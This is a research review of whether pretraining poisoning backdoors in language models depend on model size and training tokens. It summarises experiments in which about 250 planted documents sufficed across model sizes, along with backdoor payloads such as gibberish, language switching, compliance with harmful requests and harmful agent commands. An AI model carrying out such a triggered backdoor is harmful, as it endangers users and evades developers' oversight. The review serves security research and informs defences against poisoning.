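# Does the success of pretraining backdoors depend on model size and number of training tokens?

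## What a pretraining backdoor is and what is being scaled

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger. A pretraining backdoor is one that the model learns during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, from a small number of documents that someone has planted among the ordinary ones. Language models and the datasets they are trained on have both become much larger, and it isn't obvious how this growth affects an attacker's chances. More ordinary text might weaken the effect of the planted documents, but a larger model might learn more from each document, including the planted ones.

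A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (an English token averages about three-quarters of a word). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through post-training, in which they fine-tune it on example conversations, train it on people's preferences between answers, and often add reinforcement learning, where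 the model attempts tasks and receives a score.

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with a model's training data. In principle, an attacker can poison either pretraining or post-training data, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that developers often check and curate post-training data by hand, whereas nobody can verify a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. An attacker who targets pretraining needs no access to the model. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add text to the corpus, and who doesn't know the model's architecture, can't choose when the planted text appears in training, and can't influence post-training. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders can in practice alter the web data that developers collect.

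A backdoor has a trigger, which is a string or feature of the input, and a payload, which is what the model does when the trigger appears. Researchers have planted backdoors that make a model answer with gibberish, switch from English to German, repeat a confidential prompt, or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The trigger makes a backdoor hard to find, because a developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs will see ordinary behaviour. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, but then it isn't a backdoor. For example, Zhang and colleagues taught some of their models to favour one brand over another, or to get a fact of geography wrong, for any user who asked.

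### Poison count and poisoning rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in a corpus, and the poisoning rate is the share of all training tokens that those documents make up. For a single corpus, the choice between them hardly matters, because the average length of a poisoned document is enough to convert one into the other. But the same rate means more poison in a larger corpus. A rate of 0.1% is 12 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 12 billion, and 260 million in a corpus of 260 billion.

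Those two corpora were used to train the smallest and largest models in the main experiment on this question, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with fixed numbers of poisoned documents, including 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares a fixed poisoning rate with a fixed number of poisoned documents, and adds a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The two rates for the smaller corpora come from Souly and colleagues, and the other converted figures are this report's calculations, which assume the same average document length.

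| Training tokens | Poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.1% | The same in documents | 250 documents as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 million | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | about 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

If a backdoor requires poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, an attacker has to get nearly nine million documents into the largest one, whereas if it requires 250 documents, that number is the same in every row of the table.

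### Why model size and training data rise together

The corpora in the table grow with the models for a reason that has nothing to do with poisoning. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens costs roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget of compute, then, a developer who wants a larger model must train it on less text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained over 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and, in one of their three approaches, fitted the final loss (the error in predicting the next token) with the formula

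L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the added loss from the model's finite size, and the term with D is the added loss from finite training. For a given amount of compute C, the model size that minimises L grows as C^a and the number of tokens grows as C^b. The three approaches give estimates of 0.46 to 0.50 for a and 0.50 to 0.54 for b. If both are about one half, four times the compute is best used to train a model twice as large on twice as many tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same.

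That ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 205 billion. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which is four times larger, with the same training compute. A model trained at about this ratio has since been called Chinchilla-optimal.

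Before this, most developers of very large models had used about 300 billion training tokens regardless of model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens, so 0.1% of the data would have been 300 million tokens for either model. When developers scale data with model size, 0.1% is more tokens for a larger model.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that tokens should grow in proportion to parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but they still got a ratio of about 20 when they refitted the law under each interpretation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used different training data and found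 a ratio of 10 to 12, again with no clear trend as compute increased. For poisoning, the steadiness of the ratio matters more than its exact value, because a compute-optimal model that is ten times larger is trained on about ten times as much data whether the ratio is 12 or 20.

Developers now mostly ignore the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises training loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users does better to train a smaller model for much longer, which is called overtraining. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected figures for 257 base models. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for conventional (dense) models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

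Overtraining also weakens the relationship between model size and the amount of training data. A table of open models by the research organisation Epoch AI lists the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as both trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 and 29 tokens per parameter. The medians from Huang and colleagues imply roughly 7 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter model (own arithmetic), so a model ten times larger gets only about twice the data. A Chinchilla-optimal experiment at 7 billion parameters uses 140 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of that 7 trillion.

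### Pulling the two apart

Any study that keeps to the Chinchilla ratio increases model size and training data together. Between a model of 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens and one of 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, both rise by a factor of about 22. If the same 250 documents work equally well in both models, perhaps neither size nor data makes any difference, or perhaps both do and their effects cancel. In the second case, the additional clean data (training data that the attacker has not touched) would weaken the backdoor, while the larger model would need fewer examples to learn it. Souly and colleagues raise this second possibility, citing earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples.

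Telling these apart requires holding one quantity fixed. Souly and colleagues did so on a modest scale by also training their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, which varies the data at a fixed model size. Zhang and colleagues had earlier done the reverse, training models from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. This isolates the effect of size. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, every model trained on the same 100 million poisoned tokens, so both the count and the rate were constant across sizes, and comparing the models can't show which of the two matters to an attacker.

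### How to measure whether a backdoor works

The most direct measure of a backdoor's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the payload. If the payload is switching to German, the ASR is the percentage of triggered prompts after which the model switches.

A high ASR does not by itself establish a backdoor, since a broken model that answered everything in German would also score 100%. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. A stricter measure is near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a string that resembles the trigger but differs from it. A model that switched language at any odd-looking string could have a perfect ASR and excellent clean accuracy, and only near-trigger accuracy would reveal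 the flaw. The attacker wants all three figures at 100%, because somebody will notice a backdoor that activates by accident.

When the payload is gibberish, an attack's success can be measured on a continuous scale using perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is to a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to successive tokens, so if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens have much higher perplexity than fluent prose. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger increased the average perplexity per token. They count an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text has visibly degraded by that point.

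This measure works on a base model in the middle of pretraining, whereas testing whether a model obeys harmful requests usually requires first training it to refuse them. But the average increase in perplexity doesn't show how often the backdoor fires. An increase of 400 doesn't mean that it fires twice as often as it does at 200, and a moderate average could come from slightly strange text everywhere or from a mixture of fluent answers and pure noise. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the percentage of answers that were gibberish. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100 according to a separate model, which loosely means that the average token had a probability below 1%.

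### The old assumption and its rivals

Until 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning generally expressed the amount of data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.1%, or a billion tokens per trillion. A slide presentation by Vassilev for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise describes a threat from poisoning about 0.001% of the data.

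If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, then larger models are safer. They train on more data, so the attacker has to plant more text to reach that percentage, and the attacker's capacity to plant text does not grow just because a developer has bought more computers.

The opening assumption is the weak point, because it was more a convention for setting up experiments than a finding. A team that trains on a corpus of one size and reports that 0.1% poisoned data was enough has shown only that this amount was enough in that corpus, which is equally compatible with an attack needing a fixed number of documents. In its account of the work with Souly and colleagues, Anthropic calls measuring poison as a percentage unrealistic for large models, because it leads to experiments with volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

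The question is how the threshold count, the smallest poison count at which a backdoor reliably works in a given setting, changes with model size and the number of training tokens D. If a backdoor needs a fixed poisoning rate, the threshold rises in proportion to D, so going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens multiplies it by about 22. If it needs a fixed count, the threshold does not change as D grows. The threshold could also grow as D^γ for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ at one half, the same increase in tokens would multiply it by a little under 5 (own arithmetic). γ may also vary between settings. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, uses scaling exponents that depend on the regime. Model size may shift the threshold too, in which case a series of Chinchilla-optimal models can show only the combined effect of size and data.

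An intermediate answer with a small exponent γ would be hard to distinguish from a fixed count. If γ were 0.1, the threshold would rise by about 36% between the smallest and the largest corpus (own arithmetic). Souly and colleagues tried poison counts of 100, 250 and 500, and a 36% rise can fall between two of those counts and go undetected. The threshold would still grow slowly over larger ranges, roughly doubling from 12 billion tokens to 15 trillion.

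## The number of poisoned documents against their share of the data

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues directly tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. They planted the same number of poisoned documents in corpora that grew with the model, from 600 million to 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (600M, 2B, 7B and 13B), and checked whether the backdoor stopped working. If an attacker needs a fixed share, a number of documents that is just enough for the smallest model should be far too small for the largest.

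### The 72 training runs

The team trained a model of each size from scratch on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, giving 24 configurations. Two runs of the same configuration can turn out differently because training begins from random parameters, so the team trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

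The backdoor made the model output gibberish, an attack Souly and colleagues took from Zhang and colleagues. This behaviour can be observed in a base model, so the team could track the backdoor throughout pretraining instead of testing for it only at the end. But the main result therefore concerns one of the simplest behaviours an attacker could want. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training.

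At regular intervals during training, the team compared the average perplexity of text a model generated with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by 50. For example, if the text generated without the trigger has a perplexity of 20, a typical token has a probability of about 1 in 20. An increase of 50 brings the perplexity to 70 and lowers that probability to about 1 in 70.

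### Which runs succeeded

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500. By the end of training, the successful backdoors had raised perplexity by more than 200, over four times the threshold for success.

The 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents are 0.0035% of the 600M model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. For comparison with a fixed poisoning rate, the table gives the number of poisoned tokens per million training tokens in the Chinchilla-optimal runs, calculated here from the average of 1,680 tokens per document.

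| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 14 | 35 | 70 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The attack failed on the 600M model with 100 poisoned documents, which made up 14 tokens per million of its corpus. It worked on the 13B model with 250 poisoned documents, even though they made up only 1.6 tokens per million, a rate almost nine times lower. A threshold anywhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents separates the successes in the table from the failures, but no threshold on the poisoning rate does.

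Backdooring the 13B model took at most 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who had only the 600M results and assumed a fixed poisoning rate would have estimated about 2,200 to 5,400 (own arithmetic).

This rules out a single poisoning rate that holds for models of every size. It doesn't show whether more clean data weakens a backdoor in a model of a given size, because model size and the amount of training data increased together. The runs on half and double the data provide evidence on that question.

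### How the backdoor develops during training

Models can be compared partway through training as well as by their final scores. Because the poisoned documents are placed at random positions, a model halfway through training has trained on about half of them, whatever its size. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 600M and 13B models have each trained on about 125 of them by that point, but the 600M model has trained on about 6 billion tokens in all and the 13B model on about 130 billion. Comparing models at the same stage of training therefore means comparing them after about the same number of poisoned documents and very different amounts of clean text.

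The number of poisoned documents seen by a given point in training is an expected value. Because the documents are placed at random, the actual number at the halfway point varies by about 8 either way (one standard deviation, own calculation), so small differences in timing are not meaningful.

The next table gives approximate values from Anthropic's descriptions of its charts, converted into documents seen (own arithmetic).

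| Runs | Perplexity starts to climb at | Poisoned documents seen by then | Increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, 250 documents | about 75% of training | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2B, 250 documents | about 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7B and 13B, 250 documents | 55 to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| All sizes, 500 documents | 20 to 25% | 100 to 125 | 355 to 460 |

With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes nearly coincide. They stay flat for the first fifth of training or a little longer, climb steeply until just past the middle, and then fluctuate around a high level. A quarter of the way through training, the 600M model had read 3 billion tokens and the 13B model 65 billion, yet both began to produce gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. The matching curves are stronger evidence than the final scores that success depends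 on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, because two models can reach the same final score even if their curves differ earlier in training.

With 250 documents, the curves for the different model sizes spread out. The 600M model acquires the backdoor last and ends with the weakest version of it. Dilution alone would produce the opposite result, since this model had the smallest amount of clean data to dilute the poison. But larger models don't always acquire the backdoor sooner, as the 2B model's curve starts to climb before those of the 7B and 13B models.

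Part of the spread is probably due to when training stops. If a model's score starts to rise after 190 poisoned documents, a total of 250 leaves only 60 more, so training ends while the score is still rising. A total of 500 leaves 310 more, enough that the late start doesn't affect the final score. With 500 documents, the 600M model finished slightly above the two largest models, so its low score with 250 looks more like a result of training ending too early than of a lower maximum score.

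Souly and colleagues also note that the relationship between documents seen and attack success is more consistent in larger models. Anthropic's charts of perplexity against documents seen fit this. Perplexity climbs somewhere between 150 and 250 documents for the 600M model, between 100 and 200 for the 2B model, and between 100 and 125 for the 7B and 13B models. For the 7B and 13B models, it begins to climb at nearly the same point in the runs with 250 and 500 documents.

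These figures don't exactly match the earlier ones. Perplexity starts to climb for the 7B and 13B models at 140 to 150 documents in one set of charts and at 100 to 125 in the other. For the 2B model on Chinchilla-optimal data, the increase in perplexity settles above 400 in one set, but the perplexity of the triggered text is only 200 to 320 in the other. So a difference of 30 or 40 documents between two models is within the error of reading the charts, and the heights of the curves are even less reliable than the points where they start to climb.

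The flat part of the curves also helps to explain why the runs with 100 poisoned documents failed. They ended at about the point where runs with more documents were only beginning to show an effect. They may have fallen just short, at least for the larger models, which would put the threshold there closer to 100 documents than to 250. That isn't certain, because the first 125 of 500 poisoned documents are closer together in training than 125 documents spread over a whole corpus.

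### How constant is "near-constant"?

The pattern of successes and failures shows that, at each of the four model sizes, the threshold for a successful backdoor is more than 100 poisoned documents and no more than 250. The study's title calls this a "near-constant number", and some claims about the result go further. Anthropic's summary, for example, states that model size does not matter for poisoning success, which is broader than what the experiments establish.

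Two numbers in that range can differ by a factor of almost 2.5. The 13B model might need 240 documents and the 600M model 110, or the other way round, and the final results would be the same. This uncertainty is small compared with the 22-fold growth of the corpus, so the phrase is fair in that sense. But it means only that the threshold stayed within a range. Nobody has measured the threshold at two sizes and found it equal. For the same reason, 250 is the smallest number that worked among those the team tried, and there is no particular reason to think it is the smallest that would work.

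The small number of runs also limits the support for the word "reliably". All three runs with 250 documents succeeded at 7B, as did all three at 13B. If the true chance of success at either size were 37%, three out of three would happen one time in twenty (own arithmetic). Pooling all 24 runs with 250 documents, across sizes and amounts of data, raises that figure to 88%. The pooled figure is reassuring, but it assumes that success is equally likely at every size, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test.

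Results can vary widely with the random seed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes later pretraining runs with a harder payload, in which three 4-billion-parameter models had the same poison design but different seeds. By the end of pretraining, the share of triggered prompts on which the model showed the payload at least once in 32 attempts ranged from 1.3% to 85% across the three models. Gibberish seems to be a much steadier payload, judging by how similar the results are across the runs with 500 documents. But the shaded bands in the charts by Souly and colleagues show only the lowest and highest of three runs, and such bands overlap easily. They can also fail to overlap by chance. If there is no real difference between two groups of three runs, their ranges will still be separate one time in ten (own arithmetic). The late start of the 600M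 model with 250 documents may be a real effect of size, or a modest effect exaggerated by chance.

A backdoor counts as successful if the score increases by more than 50, but the final increases ranged from about 240 to over 500. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the curves level off after about 275, and the remaining 225 add little. Two models that have both levelled off will have similar scores even if one needed 120 documents to get there and the other 240. Similar final scores with 500 documents are therefore weak evidence that the models have similar thresholds. The runs with 250 documents end closer to the threshold, so they are a more sensitive test, and they also show the largest differences between model sizes.

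A substantial dependence on model size or training data would still have been hard to miss. The 600M model needed more than 100 documents. If the 13B model had needed even three times as many, that would have been more than 300, and its curve would have stayed flat in the runs with 250. If the requirement had grown in proportion to the corpus, the curve would have stayed flat with 500 as well. In the runs with 500, a delay of 100 documents in one model would have shifted its curve by a fifth of the training run, which would be easy to see on a chart where the other curves overlap.

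A difference of 20 or 30 documents, however, would be lost in the noise, as would a gradual rise in the threshold of a third over this range of sizes. In one set of charts, the 2B model's curve starts to climb at about 110 documents and the 13B model's at about 145, an increase of roughly a third. In the other set, the 13B model's curve starts to climb no later than the 2B model's. Neither set is strong enough evidence to support a claim about a trend.

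The success mark also doesn't mean quite the same thing at every model size. Larger models write text with lower perplexity, so they start from a lower base. In Anthropic's charts, the control text has a perplexity of about 25 to 50 for the 600M model and 10 to 30 for the 2B model. An increase of 50 more than doubles the perplexity in the first case and might quadruple it in the second (own arithmetic). Before the backdoor takes hold, the 600M model's triggered text also has a somewhat higher perplexity than its control text, at about 50 to 100, so a small part of its final score may have nothing to do with the poison. The final increases are in the hundreds, so none of this changes which runs count as successes, but comparisons of the increases across model sizes are rough.

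Some differences between models would not appear in these curves at any resolution. An average increase in perplexity can't show how often the backdoor fires. The curves also can't show how precisely it fires, because the team did not test these 72 models on strings that resemble the trigger, although it did so in its smaller experiments with a language-switching backdoor.

Most of this imprecision comes from testing only three poison counts, presumably to limit compute. By the 6ND rule, one 13B run takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, more than all 54 runs at 600M and 2B combined (own arithmetic). But testing five more counts between 100 and 250 at both of the smaller sizes, with three seeds each, would have added only about 40% of the compute of a single 13B run. That would have located two of the four thresholds to within about 25 documents and shown whether the 600M model needs more poison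 than the 2B model. The most important conclusion for security, that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows much more slowly than the corpus, doesn't depend on this extra precision. Extrapolating to much larger models would require it, because small differences over a 22-fold increase in model size can become large over a thousandfold increase.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

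The study by Souly and colleagues does not seem to have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by October 2026. In a paper from that month, Hu and colleagues cite it as a preprint but cite the conference versions of several other papers on poisoning. Two of Hu's co-authors, Carlini and Rando, also worked on the study, so they would probably have known of a published version.

No independent team appears to have repeated the pretraining runs. Several papers from 2026 could be mistaken for replications, but their relevance to the claim varies considerably.

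Hu and colleagues used the most similar method. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agents produce a particular harmful command. The smallest number of documents they planted was 2,500, ten times the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, and they tested it only on the 4-billion-parameter model, in a single run. After post-training, that agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of triggered prompts.

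The two experiments tested different backdoors at different stages of training, so this result is not a failed replication. Here the model has to reproduce one exact command after several further stages of training on clean data, whereas Souly and colleagues accepted any gibberish and measured their backdoor before any post-training. The comparison shows that their figure of 250 documents applies to one payload measured at one stage. For the same trigger, even poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, 200 times as much poison as in the run with 2,500 documents, produced the command on only 20% of prompts. If a fixed number of documents is enough for the command backdoor, that number is far larger than 250. The two teams also share members, so agreement between their results would not have been independent confirmation.

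*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) varies the poisoning rate but measures a preference, not a backdoor. It tests models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The poison was meant to make the model prefer one named entity to another, without a trigger. In the 65-million-parameter base model, the favoured entity won 55.3% of comparisons without poison and 58.3%, 64.8% and 73.9% at the three rates. Because the effect grows gradually and is present, though small, even at the lowest rate, it isn't clear that this sort of poisoning has a threshold count at all. The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters, because it fixes rates and never holds the number constant while the corpus grows.

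The scaling exponents in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* describe how much a model's performance on clean text deteriorates as the poisoning rate rises. A rate is a natural unit for this, since general damage to a model plausibly depends on the share of its data that is poisoned. A backdoor is supposed to leave performance on clean text unchanged, so a power law in the poisoning rate for general damage is compatible with a backdoor needing a fixed number of poisoned documents.

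*SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in an agent by fine-tuning, provides the best support from outside pretraining. It reports 161 runs on a single model, Qwen3-4B, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counts a run as a success if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. Once a backdoor was in place, more poisoned examples did not make it stronger, which fits the plateau in the pretraining curves.

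This series also covers many more counts of poisoned examples than the pretraining study, with four seeds for each combination near the threshold. However, the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, compared with 22 in the pretraining runs, and there was only one model, so the series provides no evidence about model size. It adds support to the claim that a backdoor appears after a certain number of poisoned examples rather than at a certain share of the data, but the number here is several times higher than 250, in a training set millions of times smaller than a pretraining corpus.

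## Whether more clean data weakens a backdoor

Training on more tokens can weaken a backdoor in two ways. Clean text mixed in with the poisoned documents may dilute their effect, and clean text after the last poisoned document may make the model forget what it learned from them. The two overlap, since clean text between two poisoned documents also comes after the first. They are still worth separating because backdoors survive a great deal of clean data mixed in with the poisoned documents, but much less after them.

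### Longer training at a fixed model size

Souly and colleagues trained 600M and 2B models on half, exactly and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which separates the effect of clean data from that of model size. These amounts were 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens for the 600M model and 20, 40 and 80 billion for the 2B model. With every amount of data, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor and 250 succeeded. The table gives the poisoned tokens per million training tokens and the average distance between poisoned documents, both calculated for this report.

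| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | Average gap with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6 billion | 28 | 70 | 24 million tokens |
| 600M | 12 billion | 14 | 35 | 48 million |
| 600M | 24 billion | 7 | 17.5 | 96 million |
| 2B | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 | 80 million |
| 2B | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 | 160 million |
| 2B | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 | 320 million |

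In these runs, no fixed poisoning rate separates success from failure, even for a single model. The 600M model failed to learn the backdoor at 28 poisoned tokens per million but learned it at 17.5. The 2B model failed at 8.4 but succeeded at 5.3.

The Chinchilla-optimal runs alone could not have shown this, because models might have a critical poisoning rate that falls as they grow. Some content does behave this way. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many facts the models could recall. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of its data, and improved steadily only above about 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

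Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. To minimise its overall error, a model should use capacity on the biographies only if they make up a large enough share of the training data, and this minimum share falls as the model gets larger. Their dataset contained 320,000 biographies with five facts each, whereas a backdoor is a single rule and presumably takes up very little capacity. A minimum share also can't explain why the backdoor failed in the 600M model at the higher poisoning rate but succeeded in the same model at the lower one.

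However, the amount of training data varied just fourfold. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew with the square root of the training tokens, it would only double over that range, for example from 110 to 220, and every run would still have come out as it did (own arithmetic).

The training curves are better evidence against growth that fast. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the results for all eight combinations of model and corpus overlap throughout training. If the longest runs had needed twice as many poisoned documents as the shortest, their curves would have started to climb about two-fifths of the way through training instead of one-fifth. But if the number needed grew as the number of training tokens to the power 0.1, it would rise by only 15% over a fourfold range of tokens, too little to see in these charts. So clean data may dilute the poison somewhat, with the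 effect offset by larger models being modestly easier to backdoor.

The later agent experiments can't narrow this down, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens.

### Clean data before the poison

A model that has already been trained on a lot of clean text might be harder to backdoor, regardless of how much clean text is mixed with the poison. Souly and colleagues tested this with Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The team used the checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches. A batch is the text a model processes between updates to its parameters, and each batch here held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The three checkpoints had therefore been trained on about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens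 (own arithmetic).

Three checkpoints were each trained on up to ten batches of entirely poisoned text, which taught them to switch from English to German at the trigger. With the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each batch moves the parameters), all three reached a high attack success rate (ASR) after about four batches. With their original learning rates, the three again needed roughly the same number of batches, though the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

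This experiment suggests that a model late in pretraining is about as easy to backdoor as one a quarter of the way through. It can't detect small differences, because four batches hold about 4,000 sequences and a 10% difference, about 400 sequences, would be less than half a batch. It also doesn't test dilution, because no clean text accompanied the poison.

A similar pattern holds for ordinary facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo-7B, another open model, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted passages about fictional entities and measured how much each exposure raised the probability of the correct completion. The gain per exposure did not differ significantly between the checkpoints, even though the last had been trained on almost nine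 times as many tokens as the first.

In another Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway checkpoint for 300 batches, mixing poison into clean text at rates from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned sequences, the backdoor's success rates were similar across runs, although the runs with lower poisoning rates had trained on far more clean text. At 0.1%, though, 300 batches contain only about 300 poisoned sequences (own arithmetic), so the runs with the lowest rates can be compared with the others only at small numbers of poisoned sequences.

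### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data by much more than a factor of four. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with poisoned examples shuffled in at random. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, regardless of dataset size.

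They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. The success rate of a language-switching backdoor passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

These results don't rule out some dilution. Within the interval from 50 to 90, the required number could rise by 80%, and most settings with 100,000 examples had a single run. In the Llama experiments, the dataset also included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. The rest of the dataset was harmless instructions, and only these increased as it grew. The refusals, which seem the most likely to work against the payload, always matched the number of poisoned examples. The Llama result therefore shows that unrelated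 clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't show what a large number of extra refusals would do.

The team also looked for equations that describe these results. They used symbolic regression, a computer search through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits. For Llama, with n examples in total and β poisoned ones, it gave

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

With no poison, 0.86^β equals 1, so the ASR is 0.86/n, which is almost zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.86. The exponent shrinks towards zero and the ASR rises towards its maximum of 86%. Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

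β = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/ASR)] / 0.151.

The equation includes the dataset size n only as the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 34 at n = 100,000. Squaring the dataset size adds fewer than five to the number of poisoned examples required (own arithmetic).

The equation for the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar form, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β), but it gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples for a success rate of 80%, below the 50 to 90 needed in the experiments. Rounding may explain the gap, since the printed 0.9 could stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and a value of 0.94 would give 54 to 63 (own arithmetic). The printed equation is too coarse for estimating how many examples an attack needs.

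Souly and colleagues warn that many different functions look alike over the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or to the permitted mathematical operations can produce a different equation. Their selection rule also favoured equations that include the dataset size, so its presence in the two fine-tuning equations is weak evidence that it matters. Their equation for the Pythia checkpoints omits it. A power law with an exponent of about 0.02 would pass through the same two values for Llama (own arithmetic). The fits support the conclusion that the required number grew very little while the dataset grew a hundredfold, but they can't establish that it follows log log n, especially in pretraining.

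### Clean data after the poison

Backdoors weaken when training continues on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained the last of the three Pythia checkpoints on five poisoned batches and then on the remaining clean data, nearly 1,000 batches or about 2 billion tokens. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 10 to 100 batches lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The backdoor still partly worked at the end. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poison had reduced, quickly recovered to almost 100%, so the backdoor also became more precise. A backdoor is more likely to survive in this test because the learning rate is lowest at the end of pretraining, so each clean batch changes the model very little.

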